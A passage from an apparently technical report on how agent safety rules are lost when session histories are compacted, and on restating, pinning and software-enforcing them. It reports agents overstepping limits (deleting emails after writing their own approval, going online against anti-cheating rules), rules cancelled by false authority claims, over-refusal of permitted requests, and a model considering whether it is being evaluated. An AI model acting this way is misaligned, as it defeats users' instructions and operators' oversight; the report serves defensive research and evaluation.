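| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM broke the rules in half of the trials when it worked from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude, so its good record came mainly from its own summaries. Averaged across the table, the violation rate ranged from 9% to 60% depending on the summarizer, and from 29% to 56% depending on the agent. The summarizer clearly matters more, but the agent also matters, because Claude broke the rules far less often than DeepSeek when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. This contradicts Chen's conclusion that the summarizer drives the failure and the agent doesn't.

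When Chen cut the limit on the summary's length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Dropping old messages without summarizing them led to even more violations. DeepSeek broke the rules in all 20 trials when AutoGen, a widely used agent framework, was set to keep only the most recent messages. An attacker who can get text into the agent's context can also make the summarizer more likely to leave a rule out.

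### Long tasks with many compactions

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on tasks that took hours. In their main test of whether rules were retained, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had to rebuild existing programs without the source code. The first message contained three rules against cheating: the models could not copy the original program, could not access the internet, and had to write an original implementation. The summarizing prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

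On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth almost 2.7. Some of this rise may come from differences between the models. Over all their summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. At the setting that summarized most often, Claude averaged only about five summaries per run, compared with 15 for GPT-5.4 and 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the averages for later summaries mostly describe the two GPT models.

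Losses can also build up within a session because each new summary draws on the previous one. If a rule is missing from the third summary, it will be missing from the fourth too. *CliffCompaction* (2026) makes the same point about details in general and proposes summarizing only the newest stretch of work each time. That avoids summarizing summaries, but a rule that appeared only in the first message would still be gone after the second compaction unless the agent had repeated it in the meantime.

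The loss of rules was hard to detect from task scores. When Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not measurably change, although the lower thresholds led to several times as many compactions. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction, and the drop was clear on just one of three benchmarks. An agent can look up its progress in the files it has written, so it can keep working well without the rules. An operator who checks a new compaction setting only by task success could easily miss that the rules are gone.

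Agents cheated in some of these runs, but there is no good evidence that they did so because rules were missing from the summaries. Claude broke a rule before its first compaction in 10 of the 12 runs in which it cheated. The GPT models nearly always cheated later, mostly after a summary that had left out the rule they broke, but their summaries left out most rules at almost every compaction anyway. A fairer comparison is limited to runs with no cheating before the first compaction, and is based on whether the agent broke each rule between one summary and the next.

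| Rule in the latest summary? | Times the agent broke it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 23 of 3,940 | 0.6% |
| Present | 3 of 1,040 | 0.3% |

Agents broke the missing rules about twice as often, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet access.

This result is compatible with Chen's much larger effect, because all of Chen's trials gave the agent an occasion to break the rule. An agent rebuilding a program, by contrast, may go through many compactions without any particular reason to go online.

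### Compacting instruction files

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) took the instructions for 20 real coding agents from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten them by half, using Claude Code's compaction command. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word. After one round, 53% of the rules were left, and after five rounds, each halving the text again, only 10%.

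If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would have survived five rounds. The later rounds must therefore have kept about two thirds of the rules that reached them, perhaps because the most prominent rules survived the first round. A method that identified the rules beforehand and exempted them from shortening kept all of them at half the original length, so lack of space doesn't explain the losses in the first round.

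The result is weaker evidence about real sessions than the paper's title suggests. Zerhoudi and colleagues compacted instruction files, not session histories, and Claude Code normally reloads the main instruction file from disk. They also cut off any output that exceeded the length limit before counting the rules, so some rules may have disappeared because the model wrote too much. A program labeled the rules, and many that it labeled as safety rules were probably ordinary project conventions. The experiment does show that directly ordering a model to keep rules word for word doesn't reliably work.

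It also shows that a summary can keep a rule but weaken it. The researchers counted a rule as kept if its key words survived. In a sample of outputs from several methods, human readers judged that 28% of the rules counted as kept had become weaker, mostly in heavily shortened texts that had lost a qualification. For the office assistant, "never send customer records outside the company" might become "be careful with customer records," which a search for "records" would still find even though it no longer bans sending them.

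### Why the retention figures differ so much

The highest retention rate comes from a study of 44 real Claude Code sessions. Salle and colleagues extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% when a second, stricter judge model was used. Summaries left out 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change.

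| Study and material | Share kept after one compaction |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rule in the first message of a long history | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, constraints in real software requests | 1% to 29% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues, rules in instruction files | 53% |
| Salle and colleagues, three rules against cheating | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues, constraints in real coding sessions | 81% |

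Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from what each study counted. More than a third of the constraints in the real coding sessions described features to build, which a summarizer needs in order to say what comes next. Without them, the retention rate would be 74%. The rate was about 64% for instructions about how to work and limits on what to change, which are the closest to safety rules.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of summarizer. The 17% average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary and several fairly small open models, while the real sessions used the Claude models available in Claude Code. Single studies show a similar gap. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini kept eight times as many rules as the other methods did. Claude Opus 4.6 left out far fewer rules than GPT-5.3-Codex did when both worked on the same programming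 tasks.

A rule's position and subject probably also affect whether the summary keeps it. Wang and colleagues put each rule at the start of the history, where retention was lowest, and the rule was usually unrelated to the work that followed. In real coding sessions, people give instructions throughout, often about the file they are working on. The agent may repeat these instructions in its own messages, which gives the summarizer more than one chance to include them. No study has varied all of these factors together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

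These percentages may not apply to a particular agent. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better summaries. But the rates for direct bans on an action were well below 100% in every study, including those where the prompt asked the summarizer to keep such rules.

### Testing compaction in the office assistant

The company can test how well instructions survive compaction without waiting for a failure. It can take the history of an ordinary day and insert ten typical employee instructions, such as "don't contact this customer until the lawyers reply," at points from morning to afternoon. Then it can run the harness's own compaction on this history 20 times and check which instructions appear in full in each summary. Repeating the test with a second and third compaction would show whether the losses build up.

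To test whether the losses affect compliance, the company should ask the assistant after each compaction to do something that one of the instructions prohibits, such as emailing that customer. For comparison, it should make the same request before compaction and in a session that never contained the instruction. If the assistant emails the customer only after compaction, a better summarizing prompt or a different summarizer may reduce the problem. But an instruction that must hold should be kept where the harness doesn't summarize it.

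## Restating, pinning and enforcing rules during a session

An operator can try to keep a rule in force by repeating it to the model, by pinning it so that the harness preserves it through compaction, or by having software block the forbidden action. Repetition and pinning work only if the model follows a rule that is in its context. Software enforcement doesn't depend on the model's compliance, but it covers only rules that a program can check. The experiments on repetition used format rules, research briefs and personas, while those on pinning included company policies like the office assistant's.

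### Repeating the rules at the end of the input

In the simplest version, the harness adds the rules after the latest message on every model call. *MMMT-IF* (Epstein, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models that are now old, in 71 chats about images where the user kept adding format rules, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. The table shows the per-rule compliance rate when the rules appeared only where the user first gave them and when they were all repeated at the end of the input.

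| Model | Scattered rules only | Rules repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 97% |

The models also followed the rules more reliably. When they answered each question four times, all four answers followed every rule for 43% of questions, up from 16%.

Epstein and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble both finding the scattered rules and following them. Claude's results are consistent with trouble finding them, since it followed nearly every rule once they were repeated. Gemini still broke about a quarter of the rules even when all of them came right before its answer. Repeating the rules made them more recent, showed them twice and gathered them into one list, all at the same time, so an operator whose rules are already together in the system prompt may gain less. Repetition also helped in Mittal's single-turn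 tests, often bringing compliance back to 90–100%, by Kutomanov's account.

Repeating a rule adds far more tokens if the copies stay in the history. If the office assistant's harness adds the 150-token records rule to each of 100 daily calls and removes it after each one, the model processes 15,000 extra tokens a day, or 0.25% of its total of 6 million. If every copy stays, the last call includes 100 of them, and the model processes about 760,000 extra tokens a day, or 13%.

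Repeating a rule helps less when the model already knows it and departs from it anyway. In one of Kruthof's conditions, the models had to stop twice to go back over their research brief. Some models then departed from the brief less often, but others didn't. Average adherence was about 3.5 out of 4 with or without these pauses, although a stricter judge scored one model's runs with pauses, which could hide a small benefit.

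### Restating a rule at intervals

A harness can also restate the rules every few turns. Gamage suggests finding the turn at which compliance falls below 50%, called the "safe turn depth", and restating the rules before then. For the ban on bullet points, this depth was 10.6 turns for Mistral Large 3 and 7.1 for Qwen 3.5, so the suggested intervals are at most ten and seven turns. Gamage writes in the abstract that restating the rules in time restores compliance, but none of the trials included a restatement. Gamage inferred the intervals from how compliance declined without restatement.

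The intervals would also be too long for a safety rule, because at the "safe" depth the model breaks the rule in half of its outputs. The estimate for Mistral is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 17 turns. Gamage defines the measure for sessions with the added cloud tools, but Qwen's figure of 7.1 matches the compliance rates from sessions without them. With the tools, Qwen followed the rule only 10% of the time at turn 5, the earliest point tested, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

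Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested restatement in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. To measure drift from the persona, judge models rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms after every four turns. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, compared with no intervention. A two-sentence reminder to follow the system prompt's persona reduced it by 22% to 27%. Reminding the model only after the ratings showed drift worked no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule.

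The most effective method was a short correction that another model wrote for the behavior that had drifted. It reduced drift by 87%, but this figure probably overstates the benefit. The model that wrote the corrections saw the target and current scores on the same 18 ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure drift, so it could steer the student toward the target scores. The simpler reminders may also have been visible too briefly to work well. Each one appeared for a single reply, so on the fixed schedule the student wrote 11 of its 14 replies without a reminder.

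A persona affects every reply, but a conditional rule, such as the records rule, applies only to certain actions, so the harness can send the reminder just before them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, whose harness adds a short reminder right before a decision that the agent might otherwise get wrong. The paper argues that resending the whole system prompt every few turns wastes tokens on instructions the agent doesn't need at that point. It also reports that in early experiments the agent complied noticeably more often when reminders were sent as user messages than as system messages.

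Two of OpenDev's design choices are risky for safety rules. First, its harness limits how often some reminders can appear, and if the agent still doesn't respond, the harness lets the agent's decision stand. That is reasonable for a reminder about an unfinished task, but not for a ban on leaking records. Second, it sends reminders as user messages, which may have less authority than the system prompt, so operators who do the same should test what happens when the user contradicts a reminder.

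Frequent reminders could make an agent refuse permitted work, or the agent could start to ignore them. None of these experiments varied the frequency of reminders while measuring refusals of permitted requests, so neither risk has been ruled out. There is better evidence that repetition helps a rule survive summarization. When Wang and colleagues put the same rule at several points in a long chat, summaries kept it more often. Retention rose quickly up to about ten repetitions and leveled off at around 30.

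### Pinning rules through compaction

With pinning, the harness stores the rules separately from the session history and puts them back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's version, the harness also checks that the new context contains them. Some products already do part of this. Claude Code reloads the main project instruction file from disk, and Chen says Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages through compaction.

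Chen's pinned rules averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. After compaction with pinning, seven models committed no violations in 189 trials, compared with a 30% violation rate without pinning. Five of the models also committed none in a larger repeat of 270 trials, so the true rate in these tasks is probably below 1.4%. When Chen pinned the rule among 15 unrelated rules, the models still followed it in all 60 trials.

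These results show that pinning prevents the loss of a rule, but they provide little evidence about other failures, because these models never broke a visible rule. Preserving the system prompt worked just as well, so pinning is most useful for rules that reach the agent in other ways, such as an employee's instruction or a memory entry.

Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. Chen gave three models seven kinds of permitted request that resembled the forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. The models refused 1% of these requests when the rule was pinned and 10% when it was in an uncompacted history. Each figure comes from 84 trials, so the difference is about seven refusals. Chen suggests that an explicit pinned rule helps a model tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. But compaction had also shortened the history in the pinned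 trials, which could have had the same effect.

Pinning can fail when the session contains a false claim of operator authority to cancel a rule. In Chen's tests, such claims raised the violation rate from 0% to 17%. The rate was 10% when the pinned text included a statement that nothing in the conversation could override it, but that is a difference of only four trials in 60. Chen concludes that a model can't reliably distinguish a real update from a false one when both are text in its context. The operator's authority has to come through a separate channel that session text can't imitate.

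### Keeping a register of users' rules

A harness can pin a rule only if something has identified it as a rule. That is easy for the operator's policies but harder for instructions that employees give during the day. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to collect these instructions. It reads each new user message along with the agent's previous message, to interpret requests such as "do that going forward." If an instruction would clearly still apply to an unrelated request several turns later, the model writes it as one sentence in a register. The harness adds the register after every summary.

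| Type of history | Rules kept by summaries alone | Rules kept by the register | Compliance with summaries alone | Compliance with the register added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use sessions | 12% | 94% | 54% | 96% |
| Research sessions | 5% | 95% | 54% | 96% |
| Chats | 1% | 90% | 54% | 93% |

The compliance figures come from two-option questions, so 54% is close to what guessing would produce. With the register, compliance was within about two percentage points of the rate measured when the researchers put the exact rule after the summary. Collecting the rules took 0.03 seconds for a research session with a single user message and at most 13 seconds for chats with an average of 257 user messages.

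Three features of the method could cause trouble in practice. First, the rules in the study's standard tests began with "For the rest of this session," which explicitly marks them as lasting. Summer Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" has no such phrase. Because the small model discards uncertain cases, it might miss more rules like hers. Even in the tests, it missed 12% of the rules about what the agent may do, the type closest to safety rules, compared with 3% of preferences.

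Second, the small model records only what users write. This keeps instructions in web pages and incoming emails out of the register, but it also leaves out a policy the agent read in a file.

Third, the procedure adds rules to the register but has no step for removing them. Suppose an employee says not to contact a customer until the lawyers have replied, and later says that the lawyers have approved the email. The register still holds the first instruction, so the assistant could refuse to contact the customer. The retention and compliance figures can't reveal this problem because they count missed rules, not outdated ones. A harness could show employees the register and let them delete entries.

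### Sorting text by type before shortening it

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose a related method for text that mixes rules with other material. A classifier labels each line as a constraint, a procedure, a fact, a preference or a past event. When the text has to shrink, the harness keeps constraints and procedures word for word, shortens facts and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. A program then checks that every constraint is still there. If the constraints and procedures don't fit, it flags the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some of them.

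The table compares the share of constraints that survived in the 20 agents' instruction files described earlier with the results for Claude Code's compaction command.

| Length after shortening | Sorted by type | Claude Code's compaction command |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 53% |
| A quarter | 95% | 39% |
| A tenth | 80% | 24% |
| Half, repeated five times | 96% | 10% |

The method's scores are high partly because the researchers measured only the survival of lines that a classifier had labeled as constraints, so a rule that the classifier missed didn't count as lost. A classifier can easily miss a rule that is stated as a fact. For example, an agent has to infer from "the patient is allergic to penicillin" that it must not prescribe amoxicillin. In a test of rules phrased as facts, matching typical words such as "never" found none of them, and asking a language model to label each line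 found 62%. Asking the model whether removing the line could make some action unsafe found 90%. This check took about 0.9 seconds per line, but the harness needs to run it only once, when it stores the line.

This weakness matters outside medicine too. The office assistant might read that a customer's account is in litigation, which should stop it from sending routine payment reminders. An operator can reduce the risk by stating the consequence in the text, as in "This account is in litigation, so don't contact the customer."

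In 200 medical scenarios, sorting by type preserved 95.5% of the safety constraints, compared with 81% for an ordinary summary by Sonnet 4.6. The agent acted correctly in 97% of the scenarios after sorting and 92.5% after the summary. But cutting off the end of the text did about as well as sorting. It preserved 93.5% of constraints, and 98% of the agent's actions were correct. An operator should therefore compare any elaborate method with a simple one on the same material.

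### When a restated rule still fails

Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment suggests that any method that relies on text can fail. Even when the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails.

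The same model, gpt-oss-120b, obeyed 99.7% of the time in the test where a rule came after a summary and the agent faced one request. The two results may not conflict, because an agent working through an inbox has many chances to delete something. With 46 independent chances and 99.7% compliance at each, it would delete something in 13% of sessions. The researchers don't report the number of chances, so this calculation shows only that a small failure rate per step could explain the difference.

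Another possible explanation is that summaries recast the task as deleting emails. The agent may also have taken "Keep going" as permission. The instruction appeared only once, so it moved further back as the agent continued, and this distance may have weakened its effect. The experiment tested none of these explanations. Repeating the instruction with every message would test whether distance mattered. Replacing "Keep going" with "Keep listing suggestions" would test whether the agent had mistaken it for approval.

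The agent that asked for confirmation while deleting emails had evidently retained the instruction, so better retention would not have prevented the failure. A deletion tool that waited for the user's approval would have prevented it.

### Enforcing rules in software

The harness runs the agent's tools, so it can check each call before carrying it out. It can withhold a tool, reject calls with certain contents, or hold a call until a person approves it. Compaction can't remove such a check, and a false claim of authority can't cancel it as long as the check doesn't rely on the session text for permission. Approval should come from a button or another control outside the conversation, because an agent can write text that looks like approval.

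Chen's scoring method suggests that software could enforce many rules, though the experiments described here didn't test this. In all nine tasks, a program detected violations by checking details of the agent's tool call, such as the recipient's address, the purchase price or the database command. A harness could run the same checks before each call is executed and block any call that breaks a rule. However, those tasks ended in one tool call, and real agents often have several ways to do the same thing. An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to send or delete files without using the email or deletion tool. The restriction should therefore also apply to the agent's account, for example by denying it permission to delete files.

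Many rules have one part that software can check and another that requires judgment.

| Rule | What software can do | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Never spend more than $100 without approval | Hold larger payments for approval | Whether several small purchases are really one |
| Don't delete emails until I tell you to | Withhold the deletion tool until the user approves a list | Which emails to suggest |
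| Never send customer records outside the company | Hold emails and uploads to outside recipients | Whether the content identifies a customer |
| Don't contact this customer until the lawyers have replied | Block the customer's addresses | Whether the lawyers' reply settles the matter |
| Be tactful with customers who complain | Very little | Nearly everything |

The harness can use another model to make the judgments in the last column, but enforcing the rule then still depends on a model. These rules need to stay in the text, where pinning and well-timed reminders can help.

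Software can also over-refuse. If the company blocks every email to an outside address, the office assistant can't send a price list to a customer. Requiring approval for each outside email avoids that problem, but an employee who has to approve 80 emails a day may stop reading them. The harness could instead let through messages that contain only approved public documents and hold the rest, showing the reviewer the recipient and attachments.

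The records rule should stay in the system prompt even with this check. Without the rule, the assistant may plan work that it can't finish or look for another way to send the file. To find gaps in the check, the company can give the assistant made-up customer records and tell it to send them outside the company by any means available. If any records get out, the check doesn't yet cover the route they took.

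## Measuring the trade-off between compliance and task performance

An operator can't predict from these experiments how a particular agent will respond to a particular safety text, so the operator has to test it. The test should count both violations and refusals of legitimate requests. A text that makes the office assistant break the records rule less often may also make it refuse to send records to colleagues who need them. An operator who counts only violations will tend to prefer whichever text stops the most work. The test also needs more trials than most people expect, because violations should be rare and rare events are hard to measure accurately with few trials.

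### Matched requests

The test starts with pairs of requests that differ in a single fact, which makes one of them prohibited and the other permitted. For the records rule, the company might use these:

| Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Email the overdue accounts to a debt collector | Email the overdue accounts to the accounting department |
| Send an auditor each customer's balance | Send an auditor the total of all balances |
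| Send contact details to a contractor with a company email address | Send contact details to an employee |
| Upload the customer list to a supplier's website | Upload the customer list to the company's own drive |

An assistant that refuses both requests in a pair is probably reacting to the topic and not applying the rule.

The assistant must also be able to complete every request. Chen put all the necessary data in each request and told the agent to finish with a single tool call, so that it couldn't avoid a violation by failing to find a file. But real tasks are harder and may give an agent many chances to break a rule, so some of the pairs should take many steps.

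A program can do most of the grading. The company can fill the test files with made-up customers, give each one a unique account number, and search every outgoing email and upload for those numbers. This search misses records that the assistant has reworded, so someone should also read a sample of the outgoing messages it didn't flag.

### Five conditions

The company runs each request under five conditions.

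| Condition | What the assistant has before the request | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | The same history without the rule | Against any condition with the rule: how much the rule changes |
| Short | The rule and almost nothing else | Against no rule: whether the rule works at all |
| Long | The rule and a full day's work | Against short: the effect of a long history |
| Compacted | A summary of the same day | Against long: the effect of compaction |
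| Restated | The summary, then the rule right before the request | Against compacted: how much of the loss a reminder recovers |

The rule should reach the assistant the same way it does in normal use. The records rule is in the system prompt, so the compacted condition shows only the effect of a shorter history. When the rule is an employee's instruction, the condition also shows whether the summary omits that instruction.

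The no-rule condition needs short, long and compacted versions, because a history can change an agent's behavior even without a rule in it. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, for example, agents became safer after completing ordinary tasks. If the assistant sends fewer records after a long day, researchers need the no-rule runs to tell whether the rule has become more effective or the assistant has become more cautious in general.

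Neither compaction nor distance can explain a violation in the restated condition, so pinning the rule or repeating it more often is unlikely to help.

Researchers should run the conditions in mixed order and keep every software version fixed, because a change to the model or harness halfway through could look like an effect of the instruction text. McMillan had to test Opus 4.7 with a newer version of Claude Code than the other models, and so could not tell whether the model or the software caused any difference in Opus 4.7's results.

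### Four results to record

The company should measure violations as a share of prohibited requests and over-refusals as a share of permitted ones. Task success is the share of permitted requests that the assistant completes correctly. This share can fall even if the assistant refuses nothing, for instance if it attaches the wrong file. The company should also measure how many tokens and tool calls the assistant uses, how long it takes, and how often it asks staff for approval.

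Task performance can stay steady while compliance falls. Harada and colleagues checked whether code that models wrote under style rules still passed its tests. As they added rules, the share of code that passed changed little, but the share that followed every rule fell sharply for some models. An operator who checked only whether the code worked would have missed the drop in compliance.

Some outcomes fit none of these categories. In part of McMillan's experiment, Opus 4.7 sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of writing code, and McMillan reported those sessions separately. The company should count questions separately too, because they are not always useful. If the office assistant asks whether a recipient is an employee, the question helps when the answer is unclear but is a nuisance when the answer is in the staff directory.

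### Three published measures

Chen's measure, decay, is the violation rate after compaction minus the violation rate before it:

$$\text{decay} = v(\text{summary}, r) - v(\text{full history}, r).$$

Here $v$ is the probability that the agent breaks the rule when request $r$ follows that context. Averaged over Chen's seven models, decay was 30% − 0% = 30 points. Decay is easy to interpret because it measures additional violations, but its size depends on how likely the agent is to do the prohibited thing without the rule. It will be near zero for a request that the model already refuses because of its training, even if every summary omits the rule.

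Wang and colleagues adjust for this with effective retention, which uses compliance rates from three conditions:

$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{restated}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}.$$

Effective retention is 1 when the rule has as much effect after compaction as when it comes right before the request, and 0 when it has none. When gpt-oss-120b could answer freely or call a tool, it complied 28% of the time without the rule, 32% after compaction and 99.7% with the rule restated. Its effective retention was therefore 4/71.7, or about 0.06.

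Compaction caused only part of the loss reflected in that figure. The model complied 73% of the time when the rule was still in the full history, and using 73% instead of 32% in the calculation gives 0.63. More than a third of the rule's possible effect was therefore missing before compaction. Calculating both values lets an operator separate the effect of the long history from that of the summary.

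The baseline can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues measure the no-rule rate with the full history but the other two rates with summaries. Qwen3-30B chose the compliant answer 45% of the time with the full history and no rule, and 60% of the time after compaction, even though its summaries rarely kept the rule. Much of that rise probably came from the shorter context, but the formula counts it as retention. Measuring the baseline with summaries that omit the rule would fix this.

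The formula gives (70 − 53)/(100 − 53), or 0.36, for Chen's averages, with the pinned rule in place of the restated one. The 30-point decay therefore removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's six extra violations after compaction give it a value of −0.59, which shows how unreliable the formula is with so few trials.

Gamage's safe turn depth estimates when compliance falls to 50%. If $t_1$ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, $t_2$ is the next tested turn, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the compliance rates at those turns, then

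$$\text{safe turn depth} = t_1 + \frac{c_1 - 0.5}{c_1 - c_2}\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points 53% of the time at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13. Its safe turn depth is therefore 10 + (3/16) × 3, or 10.6. Each rate comes from 30 trials, and one more violation at turn 10 would have lowered the depth to 10.0.

Mistral had the same rates at those two turns with and without the added cloud tools, so its result doesn't depend on which sessions Gamage used. Qwen 3.5's reported depth of 7.1 fits only the sessions without the tools. In the sessions with the tools, which the definition calls for, Qwen's compliance never reached 50%, so the formula has no starting point. Nemotron 120B's compliance with the tools was also below 50% at every tested turn, but its depth is reported as more than 25, the value reserved for models that never drop below 50%. The depths alone would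 therefore make Nemotron look like the most reliable of the three models.

Operators can replace the 0.5 in the formula with the compliance rate they need. At 95%, Mistral has no safe depth in the tested range, because its compliance was 73% at turn 5 even without the added tools. Gamage also suggests converting the depth into a token limit, about 15,000 for Mistral. The office assistant's context holds 13,000 tokens before the day's work begins, so that limit would end its sessions almost immediately.

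### A short and a long text for the office assistant

Suppose the company compares a 150-token text with a 3,000-token policy. It tests each version on 300 prohibited and 300 permitted requests, all different, and gets these invented results:

| | 150-token text | 3,000-token text | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12 (4%) | 6 (2%) | 2 points fewer | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| Over-refusals | 9 (3%) | 27 (9%) | 6 points more | 2.2 to 9.8 |

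For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ trials, the interval is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For violations, the standard error is 1.39 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the short text could be just as good at preventing violations. The interval for over-refusals doesn't include zero, so the test does show that the longer text increases them.

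This doesn't mean that the longer text has no benefit. The best estimate is still that it halves the violation rate, and the test was too small to confirm it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 4% and 2%, the company needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.04 \times 0.96 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.04 - 0.02)^2},$$

or about 1,140 prohibited requests per version. The result for over-refusals is already clear, so the company can spend its remaining budget on about 840 more prohibited requests for each version.

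A single combined score would have hidden this trade-off. The short text led to fewer total errors than the long one (21 versus 33 in 600 trials), but comparing totals assumes that a leaked customer list is no worse than a refused email, and that the assistant gets as many prohibited requests as permitted ones.

Comparing many versions at once can also make the best one look safer than it is. If ten versions all had a true violation rate of 3%, the best would typically score about 1.5% on 300 requests, just by luck. The company should retest the best version on new requests before relying on its score.

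### What a perfect score shows

GLM-5.1 committed no violations in 27 of Chen's trials after compaction. The Wilson interval, a standard method for rates near zero that Gamage also uses, has a simple upper end when there are no violations:

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{27 + 3.84} \approx 12\%.$$

The perfect score is therefore compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 12%, or about 10% by a one-sided calculation. With 300 trials and no violations, the 12% limit falls to 1.3%.

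Even a low violation rate adds up over many requests. At 99.5% compliance, the assistant had only a 37% chance of handling the year's 200 requests without a leak. A perfect score on 300 trials can't rule out a violation rate of 1.3%, which would lower that chance to about 8%.

For a 95% chance of no leaks in 200 requests, the assistant would have to comply 99.974% of the time. Confirming that rate would take about 11,700 trials with no violations. Few companies will run that many, so a test like this can show which text is better but rarely that a text is safe enough by itself. When one leak would be serious, the company also needs a software check.

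### Repeated runs and independent trials

These calculations assume that trials are independent. If the company had written only 30 prohibited and 30 permitted requests and run each one ten times, the ten results for a request would tend to agree. With $m$ runs per request and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, $n$ trials are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, 300 trials are worth 81. The interval for the difference in over-refusals would widen to between −1.3 and 13.3 points, so the test would no longer establish even the cost of the longer text.

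Published studies have this problem too. Chen ran each model three times on each of nine tasks, for 27 trials per model. If the three runs of a task always gave the same result, zero violations in 27 trials would be equivalent to zero in nine, and the true rate could be as high as 30%. Gamage ran every trial on a single debugging scenario, with scripted tool results and the model's randomness set to zero, so 30 trials show how consistently a model behaves in that scenario but not how often it would break the rule in others.

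McMillan handled the problem better by using mixed-effects models, which account for similarity between results from the same task. McMillan also used simulated data to estimate that, with 50 sessions per condition, the experiment had a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of file length. Simulation is the easiest way to plan a test with repeated runs, because the simple formulas don't apply.

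Writing new requests usually helps more than repeating old ones. Testing both texts on the same requests also helps, because the company can then compare the texts request by request. Suppose the assistant commits 12 violations with the short text and 6 with the long one, and all 6 are on requests where it also committed a violation with the short text. The long text then does better on six requests and worse on none. If the texts were equally good, a split that one-sided would happen only about 3% of the time. If the two sets of violations don't overlap, the long text does better on 12 requests and worse on 6, and equally good texts would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that the long text works better.

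### Judge models

Many tests use a language model to decide whether an answer follows the rules. Harada and colleagues checked how well this works by having GPT-4o grade answers that a program had already graded. With ten rules, 21.3% of answers followed every rule according to the program, and 65.7% according to GPT-4o. With five rules, the figures were 57.4% and 81.5%.

Harada and colleagues conclude that judges inflate scores more when there are more rules. But the judge may have been no less accurate with ten rules than with five, since there were more bad answers for it to miss. Even if it passed every good answer, it must also have passed at least 57% of the bad ones with five rules and at least 56% with ten. Whether or not its accuracy changed, a judge like this makes the decline look much smaller than it is.

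When violations are rare, false alarms can distort the results more than misses do. If a judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of safe runs, true violation rates of 4% and 2% will appear as 8.4% and 6.7%. The gap shrinks a little and the noise grows a lot, so detecting the difference would take about 3,800 trials per version instead of 1,140.

Comparing a judge's grades with those of people or other judges can expose a bad judge. Chen used models to decide whether a rule had survived in a summary. When three judges graded the same 81 cases, pairs agreed only 62% to 83% of the time, and one judge marked the rule as missing in every case. The company should therefore grade a sample by hand, and the sample should include plenty of real violations, because if only 2% of runs are violations, a judge that never flags anything will agree with a human 98% of the time.

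### Testing the real rule

Researchers often use formatting rules because a program can check them perfectly. McMillan describes the code comment in that study as an easily detected stand-in and warns that harder rules can also fail for other reasons, for example because the agent misunderstands them or misjudges whether a condition applies. Those may be the most common failures for the office assistant. It could begin every reply with a status line and still fail to treat a contractor as an outsider.

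A program can check recipients and search for the made-up account numbers, so the company doesn't need a stand-in for the records rule. For a rule that is expensive to grade, the company could use a formatting rule to narrow a long list of versions, then test the best few on the real rule. This makes sense only if the two rules rank the versions in a similar order, which the company can check by testing a few versions on both.

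### Models that recognize tests

An agent may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation.

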